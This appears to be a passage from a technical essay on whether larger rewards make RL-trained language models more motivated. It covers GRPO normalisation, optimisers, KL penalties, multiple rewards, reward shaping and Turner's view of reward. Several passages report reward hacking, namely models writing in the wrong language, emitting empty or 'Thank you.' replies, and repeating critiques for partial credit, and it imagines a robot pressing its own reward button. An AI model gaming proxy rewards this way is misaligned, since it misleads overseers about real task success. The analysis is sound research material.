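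Most implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The cancellation then fails for rewards about as small as that constant. If the constant is 0.001 and the reward for success is 0.0001, each success in a group with two has an advantage of about 0.07 instead of 1.73. For rewards of ordinary size, the constant makes no noticeable difference.

Rescaling also enlarges trivial differences. If seven answers score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.79, the eighth has an advantage of −2.65, the same as if the others had earned full marks and it had earned nothing. *ViRA* warns about this effect for small extra terms in a reward, and *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes how rescaling can turn a tiny bonus into a full-size update when every attempt at the main task fails.

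The two-action policy shows what the division does over a whole training run. The standard deviation of the reward is R√(p(1 − p)), so dividing by it cancels R:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \frac{2R\,p(1-p)}{R\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)} \quad\Rightarrow\quad z = 2\,\text{arcsinh}\!\left(\tfrac{t}{2}\right)$$

The probability of A is 99.0% after 10 units of training and 99.99% after 100 units, regardless of the size of A's reward. This calculation assumes very large groups. Learning slows down sooner in groups of eight, because when the policy succeeds 99% of the time, about 92% of groups contain no failures, and those groups don't change the policy.

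### What GRPO maximises

If the reward's size has no influence, it is fair to ask what GRPO is trying to increase. Davis and Recht answer this for tasks where each response is simply right or wrong. Plain REINFORCE maximises the average, across questions, of the probability p of a correct answer. GRPO maximises something close to the average of

$$\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$$

This function rises from 0 to 1 as the success rate p does, but it is steeper at both ends than in the middle. Its slope is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is one divided by the standard deviation of a right-or-wrong reward. Dividing the advantages by the standard deviation therefore has the same effect as maximising this function. Raising a question's success rate from 50% to 60% adds 0.064 to the function, while raising it from 89% to 99% adds 0.151. GRPO therefore puts more weight than REINFORCE on questions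 the model almost always or almost never gets right.

Other rescalings lead to other functions. Training only on correct answers comes close to maximising log p. Dividing by the variance (the square of the standard deviation) instead comes close to maximising the log-odds.

All of these functions reach their maximum when the model always answers correctly. Davis and Recht note that with a single question, they all pose the same problem. With many questions, they can differ in how training proceeds and, if the network can't master every question, in which ones it learns. Davis and Recht find the practical effects hard to predict and see no reason to prefer any of these functions to plain p. Switching between them changes how training effort is divided among easy and hard questions, but it doesn't make the model's final goal any larger.

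### Experiments without the division

Some researchers have removed the division by the standard deviation and only subtract the mean. Reward size then affects the advantages again, so their results could show whether this effect matters in practice.

*Part I*, a comparison of training techniques (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), tests the effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards when training language models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. On easy problems, the models soon answered almost everything correctly, so the standard deviation became very small. Dividing by it produced huge updates that destabilised training, and the models did better without the division. On hard problems, the rewards stayed varied and the division made little difference.

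A noisy scorer creates a different problem. When several answers are about equally good, most of the difference between their grades is noise, and the division makes that noise as large as a real difference in quality. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on ordinary user requests, with a second model grading the answers. Removing the division raised the model's win rate from 48.7% to 52.6% on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, and from 61.1% to 68.1% in creative writing. They found little effect on mathematics problems with reliable right-or-wrong rewards.

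Dividing rewards by their standard deviation can also improve accuracy. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the algorithm on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on school mathematics. On the harder problems, final accuracy was 87.1% when the algorithm used a separate standard deviation for each prompt, 85.3% when it used one for the whole batch, and 84.2% with no division. In a 7-billion-parameter model that could already solve 68% of its training problems, the three versions finished between 85.4% and 86.1%, too close to tell which was better.

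According to Ge and colleagues, dividing by the standard deviation helps because the best step size differs between prompts, and the standard deviation is a rough guide to it. They calculate that in groups of eight, the division multiplies the update by between 2 and 3 unless all eight attempts get the same result, so it can give one prompt at most 1.5 times the weight of another.

These comparisons show that it matters how heavily training weights one prompt relative to another. They don't show whether a larger reward produces a more determined model, because they did not vary the size of the reward for success within each task.

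Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, tested a method that gives a smaller reward for each correct answer as a task gets easier. Each prompt has a total reward of 1, divided equally among the correct answers. If only one of eight attempts succeeds, it receives the full 1, and if seven succeed, each receives one seventh. When they added this method to GRPO, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model on five mathematics and physics tests rose from 59.9% to 66.5%.

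The smaller rewards did not make the model more hesitant. Across the algorithms that Jia and colleagues tested, adding the budget generally made the policy's answers less random during training. If smaller rewards always produced weaker tendencies, the answers should have become more random. A policy can also become less random by settling on wrong answers, but here accuracy rose as well.

### Optimisers and clipping

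Dropping the division does not guarantee that reward size will reach the weights. Training a language model usually involves an optimiser, a procedure that turns each gradient into a change in the weights. One of the most common is Adam. For every weight, it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and changes the weight by

$$\alpha\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \delta}$$

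where α is the learning rate and δ is a very small constant. If every reward is ten times as large, every gradient is too. Then m is ten times as large, v is a hundred times as large, and √v is ten times as large, so the ratio stays the same. A steady gradient of 0.002 and a steady gradient of 0.2 both move the weight by about α per step.

Ge and colleagues, who used a variant called AdamW, cite this as one reason why their versions of GRPO gave similar results. The optimiser cancels a constant factor that applies to all prompts, leaving only the differences in weight between prompts. They add that a factor that changes during training doesn't fully cancel.

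Suppose training has been running with a steady gradient, and developers then raise the reward from 1 to 10. With the settings Ge and colleagues used, m, the running average of the gradient, adjusts over about ten steps, but v, the running average of its square, takes about a thousand. Updates to the model therefore grow to about five times their former size after 17 steps, then shrink, and after a thousand steps they are only about 25% larger than before the raise. If the reward had been 10 from the start, the larger size would have had almost no effect.

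Gradient clipping limits the effect of reward size more abruptly. Engineers set a maximum length for the gradient and shorten any longer gradient to that maximum, keeping its direction. If the maximum is 1 and a reward of 1 produces a gradient of length 0.5, a reward of 10 would produce a length of 5 and a reward of 100 a length of 50, but clipping cuts both to 1. The two larger rewards then have the same effect, which is twice that of the reward of 1.

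Proximal Policy Optimization and GRPO also clip the ratio between an answer's new probability and its old one. Once the ratio passes a limit, often 1.2, a good answer stops contributing to the update until the next batch. The size of the reward still matters, however. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows that multiplying all the advantages by a positive number multiplies the clipped objective by the same number. Clipping does reduce how much a large reward can change the policy within one batch, although Jia and colleagues caution that it sets no firm limit on how far the policy can move.

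Some developers set the reward scale themselves. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) switched off the division by the standard deviation when they trained four language models on writing and instruction-following. But they had already converted every part of the reward to a scale from 0 to 1, so no answer could earn 100.

### A penalty lets reward size set the end point

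In the cases so far, a larger reward has at most made training reach the same policy sooner. That changes when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Developers add the penalty to keep the model from changing too much as it learns to score higher. Ge and colleagues note that recent work on reasoning often leaves it out, because training without it can be faster and work better.

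The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the measure of difference between two distributions that Mallen used for internal influence. Training now maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference policy and β sets how heavy the penalty is.

In the two-action case, shifting a little probability from B to A gains R for each unit of probability shifted. The penalty for the same shift rises by β(z − z<sub>ref</sub>), where z<sub>ref</sub> is the log-odds in the reference model. The further the policy has already moved, the more the next shift costs. The best policy is the one for which the gain and the cost are equal:

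$$z = z_{\text{ref}} + \frac{R}{\beta}$$

For any number of possible answers, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer y by an exponential factor:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

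$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

With β at 0.5, the best policy takes action A this often:

| Reward gap between A and B | Added log-odds | From 50% in the reference model | From 1% in the reference model |
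|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 3% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 7% |
| 2 | 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 10 | 20 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Among the cases with a single reward, this one best supports the common intuition. Making the reward ten times larger adds a little over 2 to the log-odds in plain training, but here it multiplies the change in log-odds by ten, from 2 to 20. Further training will not close the gap, because the policy with the smaller reward has already reached its optimum.

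Only the ratio of the reward to β matters. A reward of 10 with β at 5 gives the same policy as a reward of 1 with β at 0.5, so you can't infer anything about the trained policy from the size of the reward alone. And if the reference model gives an answer a probability of exactly zero, no reward can raise that probability, because the reward only multiplies it.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for keeping its choices varied, works the same way. Developers often use it to encourage exploration. Dymetman shows that it is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference model gives every action the same probability. With two actions, the log-odds then settle at R/β.

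### When the penalty is very small

Developers often set β far below 0.5. Jia and colleagues give the example of a reward gap of 1 with β at 0.001. The best policy then multiplies the reference odds by e<sup>1000</sup>, a number with 435 digits. Rewards of 1 and 2 still give different odds under the formula, but both mean practical certainty, and training stops long before the policy gets there.

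*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) finds a related limit for a learner that has to discover by trial and error how much reward each action gives. The paper bounds how much the learner loses while learning, compared with the best policy. When the penalty is weak enough, this bound no longer depends on the penalty's strength, and the problem resembles learning without a penalty. For rewards between 0 and 1, four actions and 10,000 tries, this begins at a β of about 0.02.

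Jia and colleagues also tested reward size directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with the version of GRPO that skips the division:

| Reward gap | β | Gap divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.001 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 |

The higher the ratio, the sooner accuracy stopped improving, and the run with the lowest ratio ended with lower accuracy than the others. This doesn't show that a larger reward builds a stronger tendency in the best policy, because even at the lowest setting the formula multiplies the odds of a rewarded answer by e<sup>200</sup>, which makes that answer practically certain. The difference in accuracy must therefore come from how the runs approached that policy, or from how far they got before training ended. The lowest setting also changed β along with the reward, and Jia and colleagues say that the comparison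 doesn't isolate the ratio as the cause or establish where the runs would eventually finish.

### Where the penalty enters

The formula for the best policy assumes that training keeps the reward and the penalty on their original scales, but GRPO does not. As Liu and colleagues describe, it calculates the advantages from the rewards alone and adds the KL penalty to the training objective separately. By then, dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards has already removed their scale, so the reward is equally strong relative to the penalty whether success is worth 1 or 100.

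Davis and Recht give a formula for the average GRPO update for any group size, which can be used to calculate where the two forces balance. For the two-action policy with even starting odds, β at 0.5 and groups of eight, they balance at log-odds of about 5.25, or a probability of 99.5%. That is well above the 88% that maximizes the original objective for a reward of 1. A developer could make the policy more cautious by raising β, but lowering the reward would have no effect.

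Developers can instead subtract the penalty from each answer's reward before calculating the advantages. An answer's combined score is then

$$r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Dividing by the standard deviation now scales the reward and the penalty together, so their ratio stays the same. When β is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the policy picks A 88% of the time, A scores 1 − 0.5 log(0.88/0.5), or about 0.72. B earns no reward, but the policy picks it less often than the reference model did, so the penalty becomes a bonus and B also scores about 0.72. Because the scores are equal, both advantages are zero and the policy stops changing. If the reward were 2, A would score 1.72, and its probability would keep rising until it reached 98%, where the two scores would be equal.

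| Training method (β = 0.5, even starting odds) | Success pays 1 | Success pays 2 | Success pays 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No division | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |
| Division, with a separate penalty | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Division, with the penalty inside the reward | 88% | 98% | almost 100% |

Adam doesn't change this pattern, because it receives the reward and penalty gradients already added together and rescales both by the same amount. Two teams could train on the same task with the same rewards and the same β, and reward size could matter for only one of them because they subtract the penalty at different points in the code.

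### Reliability, and how hard it is to undo

In the situations that training covered, a larger reward makes the log-odds of the task action rise faster in plain training and end higher under a KL penalty. Both effects concern reliability, one of the six meanings of strength. The calculations can't give an exchange rate because the examples contain no second goal to trade against the first. They also can't measure breadth, since the examples contain no unfamiliar situations.

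If training includes an entropy bonus of fixed weight, doubling the reward gives exactly the same best policy as keeping the original reward and halving the sampling temperature after training. Either change can make the model more reliable, but lowering the temperature doesn't make it want its task more. So if training with a larger reward produces the same probabilities, those probabilities alone aren't evidence that the model wants its task more.

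Resistance to further training is a partial exception. Suppose developers switch to giving a reward of 1 for B and nothing for A. A policy that learned to choose A 94% of the time after 10 units of training with a reward of 1 needs another 10 units to return to even odds. A policy that reached 99.5% with a reward of 10 needs 100. It chooses A only slightly more often, but takes ten times as long to reverse because it rarely tries B and so seldom earns the new reward.

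Much of that difference goes away if developers show the policy examples of B instead of waiting for it to try B. Returning to even odds then takes about 1.8 units of training for the first policy and 3.1 for the second. The larger reward had mostly made the policy less likely to discover B, and the policy was much easier to retrain once it was shown examples.

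## Several rewards, costs of effort, and dense rewards

Multiplying a single reward by ten often leaves the trained policy unchanged, because rescaling removes the factor. But developers often train with several rewards at once. They may reward a programming agent for passing tests and for tidy code, and subtract reward for every extra step. Rescaling the total doesn't change the ratios between these amounts, so raising one while the others stay fixed can change what the policy learns.

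### Two rewards in one total

Suppose a programming agent earns a reward of 1 for tidy code and 10 for code that passes its tests. The developers add the two rewards and train with GRPO. Of four attempts, one is tidy but fails the tests, one passes but isn't tidy, one does both and one does neither. The totals are 1, 10, 11 and 0, with an average of 5.5 and a standard deviation of 5.02, so the advantages are −0.90, +0.90, +1.09 and −1.09.

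Passing the tests adds 1.99 to an attempt's advantage and tidiness adds 0.20, so passing counts ten times as much. If both behaviours earned a reward of 1, each would add 1.41. In this example, raising the reward for passing from 1 to 10 therefore strengthens the push towards passing by 41%, but its main effect is to weaken the push towards tidiness, by 86%.

A reward has this effect only if it differs between attempts. If all four attempts pass, the 10 cancels out and tidiness alone determines the advantages. A reward's influence therefore depends on how much it varies within the group, which is determined by the reward's size and how often the policy earns it. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for very large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided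 by the standard deviation of the total reward. In the example, this gives correlations of 0.10 for tidiness and 0.995 for passing.

Noise also adds to a reward's variation. In one of their experiments, a policy chose among 50 options and received three rewards, each reflecting the quality of the chosen option plus random noise. The standard deviations of the noise in the three rewards were 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, even though they were better guides to quality.

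Ichihara and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. GRPO raised the readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually wrote simple English instead of Japanese. When they trained it to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training. This happened partly because the readability reward gave high scores to text in the wrong language. Adding a penalty for such text cut the share to 1.2%.

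### Rebalancing the rewards

*MO-GRPO* addresses this by rescaling each reward separately and then adding the results. This cut the share of non-Chinese outputs to 5.6% without the extra penalty. Fixing the scale of each reward before training worked almost as well in the Japanese task, which suggests that the improvement came from the balance between the rewards.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also rescale each reward separately, then rescale the sum across the whole batch. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a reward of 0 or 1 for using the required format. Averaged over five runs, the model used the correct format 80.7% of the time and had an accuracy of 32.8%, compared with 76.3% and 30.2% under GRPO.

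When Liu and colleagues kept the summed reward but dropped the division by the standard deviation, the model never learned the format. The relative size of the two rewards can't explain the failure by itself, because GRPO used the same ratio. One possible reason is that, without the division, small differences in format are no longer enlarged when all the attempts are equally correct. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training.

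*CorrGRPO* keeps the ratio between the rewards and changes only the number that divides their total. In a worked example with three rewards, one large reward supplies 91.1% of the variance that GRPO uses for rescaling, so it largely determines how far GRPO shrinks the other two. *CorrGRPO* instead divides by a number that depends only on how strongly the rewards correlate. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on four programming tests from 47.3% to 51.5%.

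The three approaches treat the tidy-code example as follows:

| Method | Tidy code adds | Passing the tests adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the total (GRPO) | 0.20 | 1.99 |
| Rescaling each reward separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dividing by the correlations only | 0.71 | 7.07 |

If developers rescale each reward separately, the reward for passing could be 1 or 1,000 and the policy would learn the same thing. To make passing count for more, they have to apply a weight after the rescaling.

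### From a reward ratio to an exchange rate

An agent trained with a reward of 10 for passing tests and 1 for tidy code can learn to want passing tests ten times as much as tidy code only if the two rewards conflict in training. This ratio is an exchange rate, one of the six meanings of strength.

Suppose every training problem has a solution that is both tidy and correct. The best policy writes that solution whether the reward for correctness is ten times the reward for tidiness, equal to it, or a tenth of it. Training then does not determine what the agent will do when it must choose between the two, because a policy that would sacrifice tidiness earns the same rewards in training as one that would sacrifice correctness.

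Suppose that on some problems a tidy approach passes 40% of the time and a messy approach passes 60% of the time. If passing earns P and tidiness earns 1, the tidy approach earns 0.4P + 1 on average and the messy one earns 0.6P. The messy approach is better whenever P is above 5. Policies trained to the optimum with P at 10 and at 1,000 would both choose the messy approach, so an observer could conclude only that P was above 5.

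To teach a more exact exchange rate, training has to include choices between options with nearly equal expected reward. With P at 10, the messy approach is worth choosing if it raises the chance of passing by more than 10 percentage points. A policy that chooses it for a gain of 11 points but not for a gain of 9 has an exchange rate between about 9 and 11. That rate may not carry over to conflicts between tidiness and a goal that earned no reward in training, such as meeting a user's deadline.

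Experiments in *GDPO* show that lowering a reward's weight can have little effect on a model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They lowered the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. With the training method GRPO, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers by less than half a percentage point on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25.

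Their explanation is that giving a short answer is much easier than giving a correct one. In a related run, a smaller model was earning almost the maximum reward for length within about 100 training steps. A short answer earned that reward even if it was wrong, so the model could get it on problems it couldn't solve.

They then gave the length reward only for correct answers. Under GRPO, the share of overlong AIME answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, and accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. With separate rescaling, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. Lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the number of overlong answers. The same weights had different effects because the new rule changed which behaviours competed.

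### When effort has a price

A cost of effort is a negative reward that competes with the reward for success, so the size of the success reward directly affects persistence.

Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent can quit at any time without further penalty. If success is certain, a task with a reward of 1 is worth doing if it takes up to 10 steps, and one with a reward of 10 is worth doing if it takes up to 100. A policy that learns the best behaviour will therefore take on tasks up to ten times as long when the reward is ten times as large. This is the closest that training comes to the everyday idea that better pay brings more effort.

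The relationship is weaker if the agent doesn't know whether it can succeed. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible, and each attempt at a possible task succeeds 30% of the time. Every failure makes it more likely that the task is impossible. The best policy is to keep trying as long as the reward times the chance that the next attempt succeeds is greater than the cost of 0.1.

| Reward for success | Longest job worth doing if success is certain | Failed attempts before quitting if half the tasks are impossible |
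|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 steps | 2 |
| 10 | 100 steps | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 steps | 16 |

In the uncertain case, each further tenfold increase in the reward adds only six or seven attempts, because repeated failure soon makes success very unlikely.

Multiplying the reward and the cost by the same number has no effect in either case. With a reward of 10 and a cost of 1 per step, the agent quits at the same point as with a reward of 1 and a cost of 0.1. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the optimal policy unchanged if training includes no penalty such as the KL term. Dividing the total by its standard deviation also preserves the ratio between reward and cost. Rescaling them separately removes that ratio, so a developer who did this could raise the success reward from 1 to 10 without making the policy any more persistent.

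If effort carries no penalty, even a tiny reward is reason enough to keep trying forever, so a thousandth attempt need not be a sign of a strong drive. Something similar happens when language models learn to reason before answering. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer usually gets the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000, and argues that this inadvertently encourages models to generate thousands of tokens.

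Developers can discourage this by penalizing length. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports tests of five length penalties, from 0 to 0.4, on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Larger penalties reduced token use more, by up to 50% at the accuracy the models had before training, while smaller penalties gave higher accuracy. These experiments varied the penalty and kept the reward fixed, but without a KL penalty, halving the length penalty has the same effect on the best policy as doubling the reward.

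The size of the penalty on effort also determines how much success the policy loses. The best length for an answer is the point where the penalty for another token equals the expected reward it adds. According to *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025), a fixed penalty therefore stops the reasoning before accuracy peaks. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) warns that a large penalty can make a model collapse into very short, wrong answers.

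A policy can learn the right amount of persistence without comparing reward with cost. An agent trained with a reward of 1 per job and a cost of 0.1 per step might compare the two before each job, or it might have learned the rule "turn down any job longer than 10 steps". A tester could tell these apart by telling the agent that each step now costs 0.2. An agent that compares reward with cost would lower its limit to 5 steps, while one that follows the rule would keep it at 10.

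### Dense rewards that preserve the best policy

Reward density is separate from reward size, since developers can give the same total reward all at once at the end or in small amounts along the way. They usually add intermediate rewards because it is hard to tell from a single reward at the end which steps helped. This practice, called reward shaping, can teach a model the wrong behaviour. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

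The standard solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Developers assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra reward of

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where a is the action and γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that reduces the value of later rewards. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with these extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them, whatever potentials the developers choose.

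To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps. Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential is the same for every policy. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the potential at the end of an episode must not depend on what the agent did, and that developers usually ensure this by setting it to zero. Otherwise the agent could gain by ending the episode in a state with a high potential.

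A small version of the cyclist's problem appears in lecture slides on the theorem, Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). The cyclist starts at the first of four positions in a row. Each move forwards or backwards costs 1, and moving from the last position to the goal earns 100. The developers can add a bonus of 3 for every forward move, or they can give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, with 9 at the goal as well. With γ at 1, the totals are:

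| Route | Original reward | With the bonus | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 97 | 106 | 106 |
| One move back on the way | 95 | 107 | 104 |
| Fifty moves back on the way | −3 | 156 | 6 |

With the bonus, every detour earns an extra 1, so the cyclist earns the most by never arriving. With potentials, a move back subtracts an extra 3, which cancels the 3 gained by repeating the forward move. Every route then earns exactly 9 more than it did originally, so the best route doesn't change.

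These extra rewards can still speed up learning, because the agent finds out sooner which moves were good. Suppose the developers set each position's potential to the highest reward still obtainable from there (97, 98, 99 and 100), and set the goal's potential to zero. Every move towards the goal then earns 0 and every move back earns −2, so the agent can tell a good move from a bad one immediately, without reaching the goal first.

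Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, these rewards produce the same updates as starting with better estimates of how good each state is. Bahrpeyma cautions that the exact equivalence may not hold for neural networks.

In policy-gradient training, the potentials can act as a baseline. If the potential is zero at the end, the extra rewards after state s add up to −Φ(s). An algorithm that credits each action with the rewards that follow it therefore subtracts Φ(s), which can make the updates less noisy without changing their average. Other algorithms, such as standard GRPO, credit every action with the answer's total reward. With γ at 1, the extra rewards then add the same constant to every answer to a prompt. Subtracting the group average removes this constant, so the extra rewards have no effect. The constant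 also doesn't change the best policy under a KL penalty.

The theorem is about which policy is best, not how long the agent takes to learn it. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that badly chosen potentials can make learning arbitrarily slow, for example by steering the agent away from useful states. If training stops early, dense rewards can leave the policy either more or less reliable than it would have been without them.

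### Dense rewards that add new goals

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that extra reward based on a potential is the only kind that can't make a worse policy optimal in any environment. The only other change to the rewards with this guarantee is multiplying them all by a positive number.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows how little extra reward this can take. In its three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then a goal state with a large reward M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state and has to wait a long time before it can leave again. It can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely, earning −1 per step.

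Suppose M is 100 and the average wait in the common state is 100 steps. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Now suppose the developers give the intermediate state a reward of M/20, which is 5, to encourage progress. Under the new rewards, cycling earns 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy is then to stay there and never reach the goal. Under the original rewards, that policy earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

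Any reward above 0.99 for the intermediate state would have the same effect in this case, even though 0.99 is only about 1% of the reward for the goal. Giving the state a potential of 5 instead would be harmless, because with γ at 1 the agent would gain 5 on entering the state, gain nothing while it stayed, and lose 5 on leaving.

According to Marklund and colleagues, this failure is likely when the agent can't return often to high-reward states and can easily stay in or return to a state that is useful only as a step towards them. Their theorem covers only the three-state example, but they describe a similar case in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a reward learned from human feedback climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there, because the learned reward was high at that point.

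When people choose between two pieces of behaviour, they often judge by how promising the situation looks at the end. Standard methods of learning rewards from these choices assume that people judge only what has already happened. Marklund and colleagues show that in a simple model of such choices, the learned reward becomes a measure of how promising each state is. A means to the goal then earns reward as if it were the goal itself, even though nobody deliberately rewarded it.

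Rewarding a language model for each reasoning step has both benefits and risks. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, using a second model to score every step. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed after 25 updates. Average accuracy on five tests fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by update 80. Steps that set out an approach scored higher than attempts to carry it out, and the model learned to set out approaches without solving the problem.

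They then judged each answer by its worst step, so adding high-scoring steps could not raise the total. This model averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct final answers. On one of the tests, it reached the same accuracy as that model with about 30% as many updates. But after 270 updates it too began to exploit the step scores, giving irrelevant replies such as "Thank you." or no reply at all. Adding rewards for correct final answers on a tenth of the problems reduced this and raised the average to 53.3%.

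Other developers have seen models repeat whatever earns partial credit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that restate early steps of a solution. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model learned to repeat the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

More frequent rewards therefore don't in themselves make a policy value the original outcome more. Potential-based rewards only change how fast it learns, while other dense rewards can add new targets, which may look like a stronger drive to finish the task. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, with a penalty of 0.1 for each step and a reward of 1 for completion. Finishing gives a total reward of -1, so the best policy is to quit at once. If the developers add a reward of 0.2 for every step, each step has a net reward of 0.1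 and the best policy is to complete the job. The agent now seems more persistent, but it would get even more reward from a job that never ended. If the developers instead use a potential that rises by 0.2 with each step and returns to zero when the agent finishes or quits, the agent loses all the added reward at the end, and the best policy is still to quit at once.

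## The view that reward shapes cognition without becoming the goal

The third premise is that a strong tendency to do a task is a motivation to do it. The tendency could instead be a habit, as in the heavily trained animals that kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted.

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner gives his view of what rewards produce inside a network. He starts with a standard textbook's definition of reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". He thinks many researchers, including the textbook's authors, wrongly expect the trained agent to pursue that signal.

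A reward of 10 instead of 1 would be a greater incentive only to an agent that pursued reward. Otherwise, the size of the reward matters only through the changes it makes to the weights.

### From updates to values

Turner's argument has four steps:

1. A reward affects a policy by changing its weights, so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations.
2. The change strengthens the computations that were producing the rewarded action.
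3. Those computations are usually about the world, such as where an object is, and seldom about reward.
4. Training therefore builds up computations about the world. The most direct way for an agent to start pursuing reward for its own sake is for thoughts about reward to be steering its actions already when the rewards arrive.

In Turner's main example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot acts on rules such as "if there is rubbish near the centre of view, grab it", and each press strengthens them. If the robot later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself, which would make it more likely to press it again. Turner sees no reason why it would want that, because its training has strengthened only thoughts about rubbish. It may even have a reason to leave the button alone, because a robot that came to care about button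 presses would put less rubbish in the bin.

On this view, an agent can still come to seek reward. Turner imagines someone eating pizza with friends. The pleasant taste strengthens whatever thoughts led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to see my friends". If the person had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the taste would strengthen that thought, and over time they would act more often for the sake of reward.

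Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over the task when it can have only one of them. An agent could meet this definition without explicitly representing reward.

He also concludes that a reward is an instruction for changing a network, unlike a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how good they are. His clearest example is reward shaping, where developers can give a simulated cyclist points for moving forward without thinking that any position on the road is valuable in itself.

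This conclusion is too strong for some training setups. When two rewards often conflict in training, as rewards for tidy code and for passing tests can, a near-optimal policy will behave as if outcomes were ranked by their rewards, whatever the developers intended.

*Models Don't “Get Reward”* (Ringer, 2022), written to restate Turner's main point more clearly, compares training to breeding. Ringer imagines asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding those that do and killing those that don't. After enough generations the dogs sit on command, though no dog has ever had a biscuit. In the usual explanation of reinforcement learning, by contrast, a dog learns to sit because sitting earns biscuits. In Ringer's picture, a larger reward would correspond to more puppies for the dogs that sat, which would make sitting spread faster without strengthening any dog's wish to sit.

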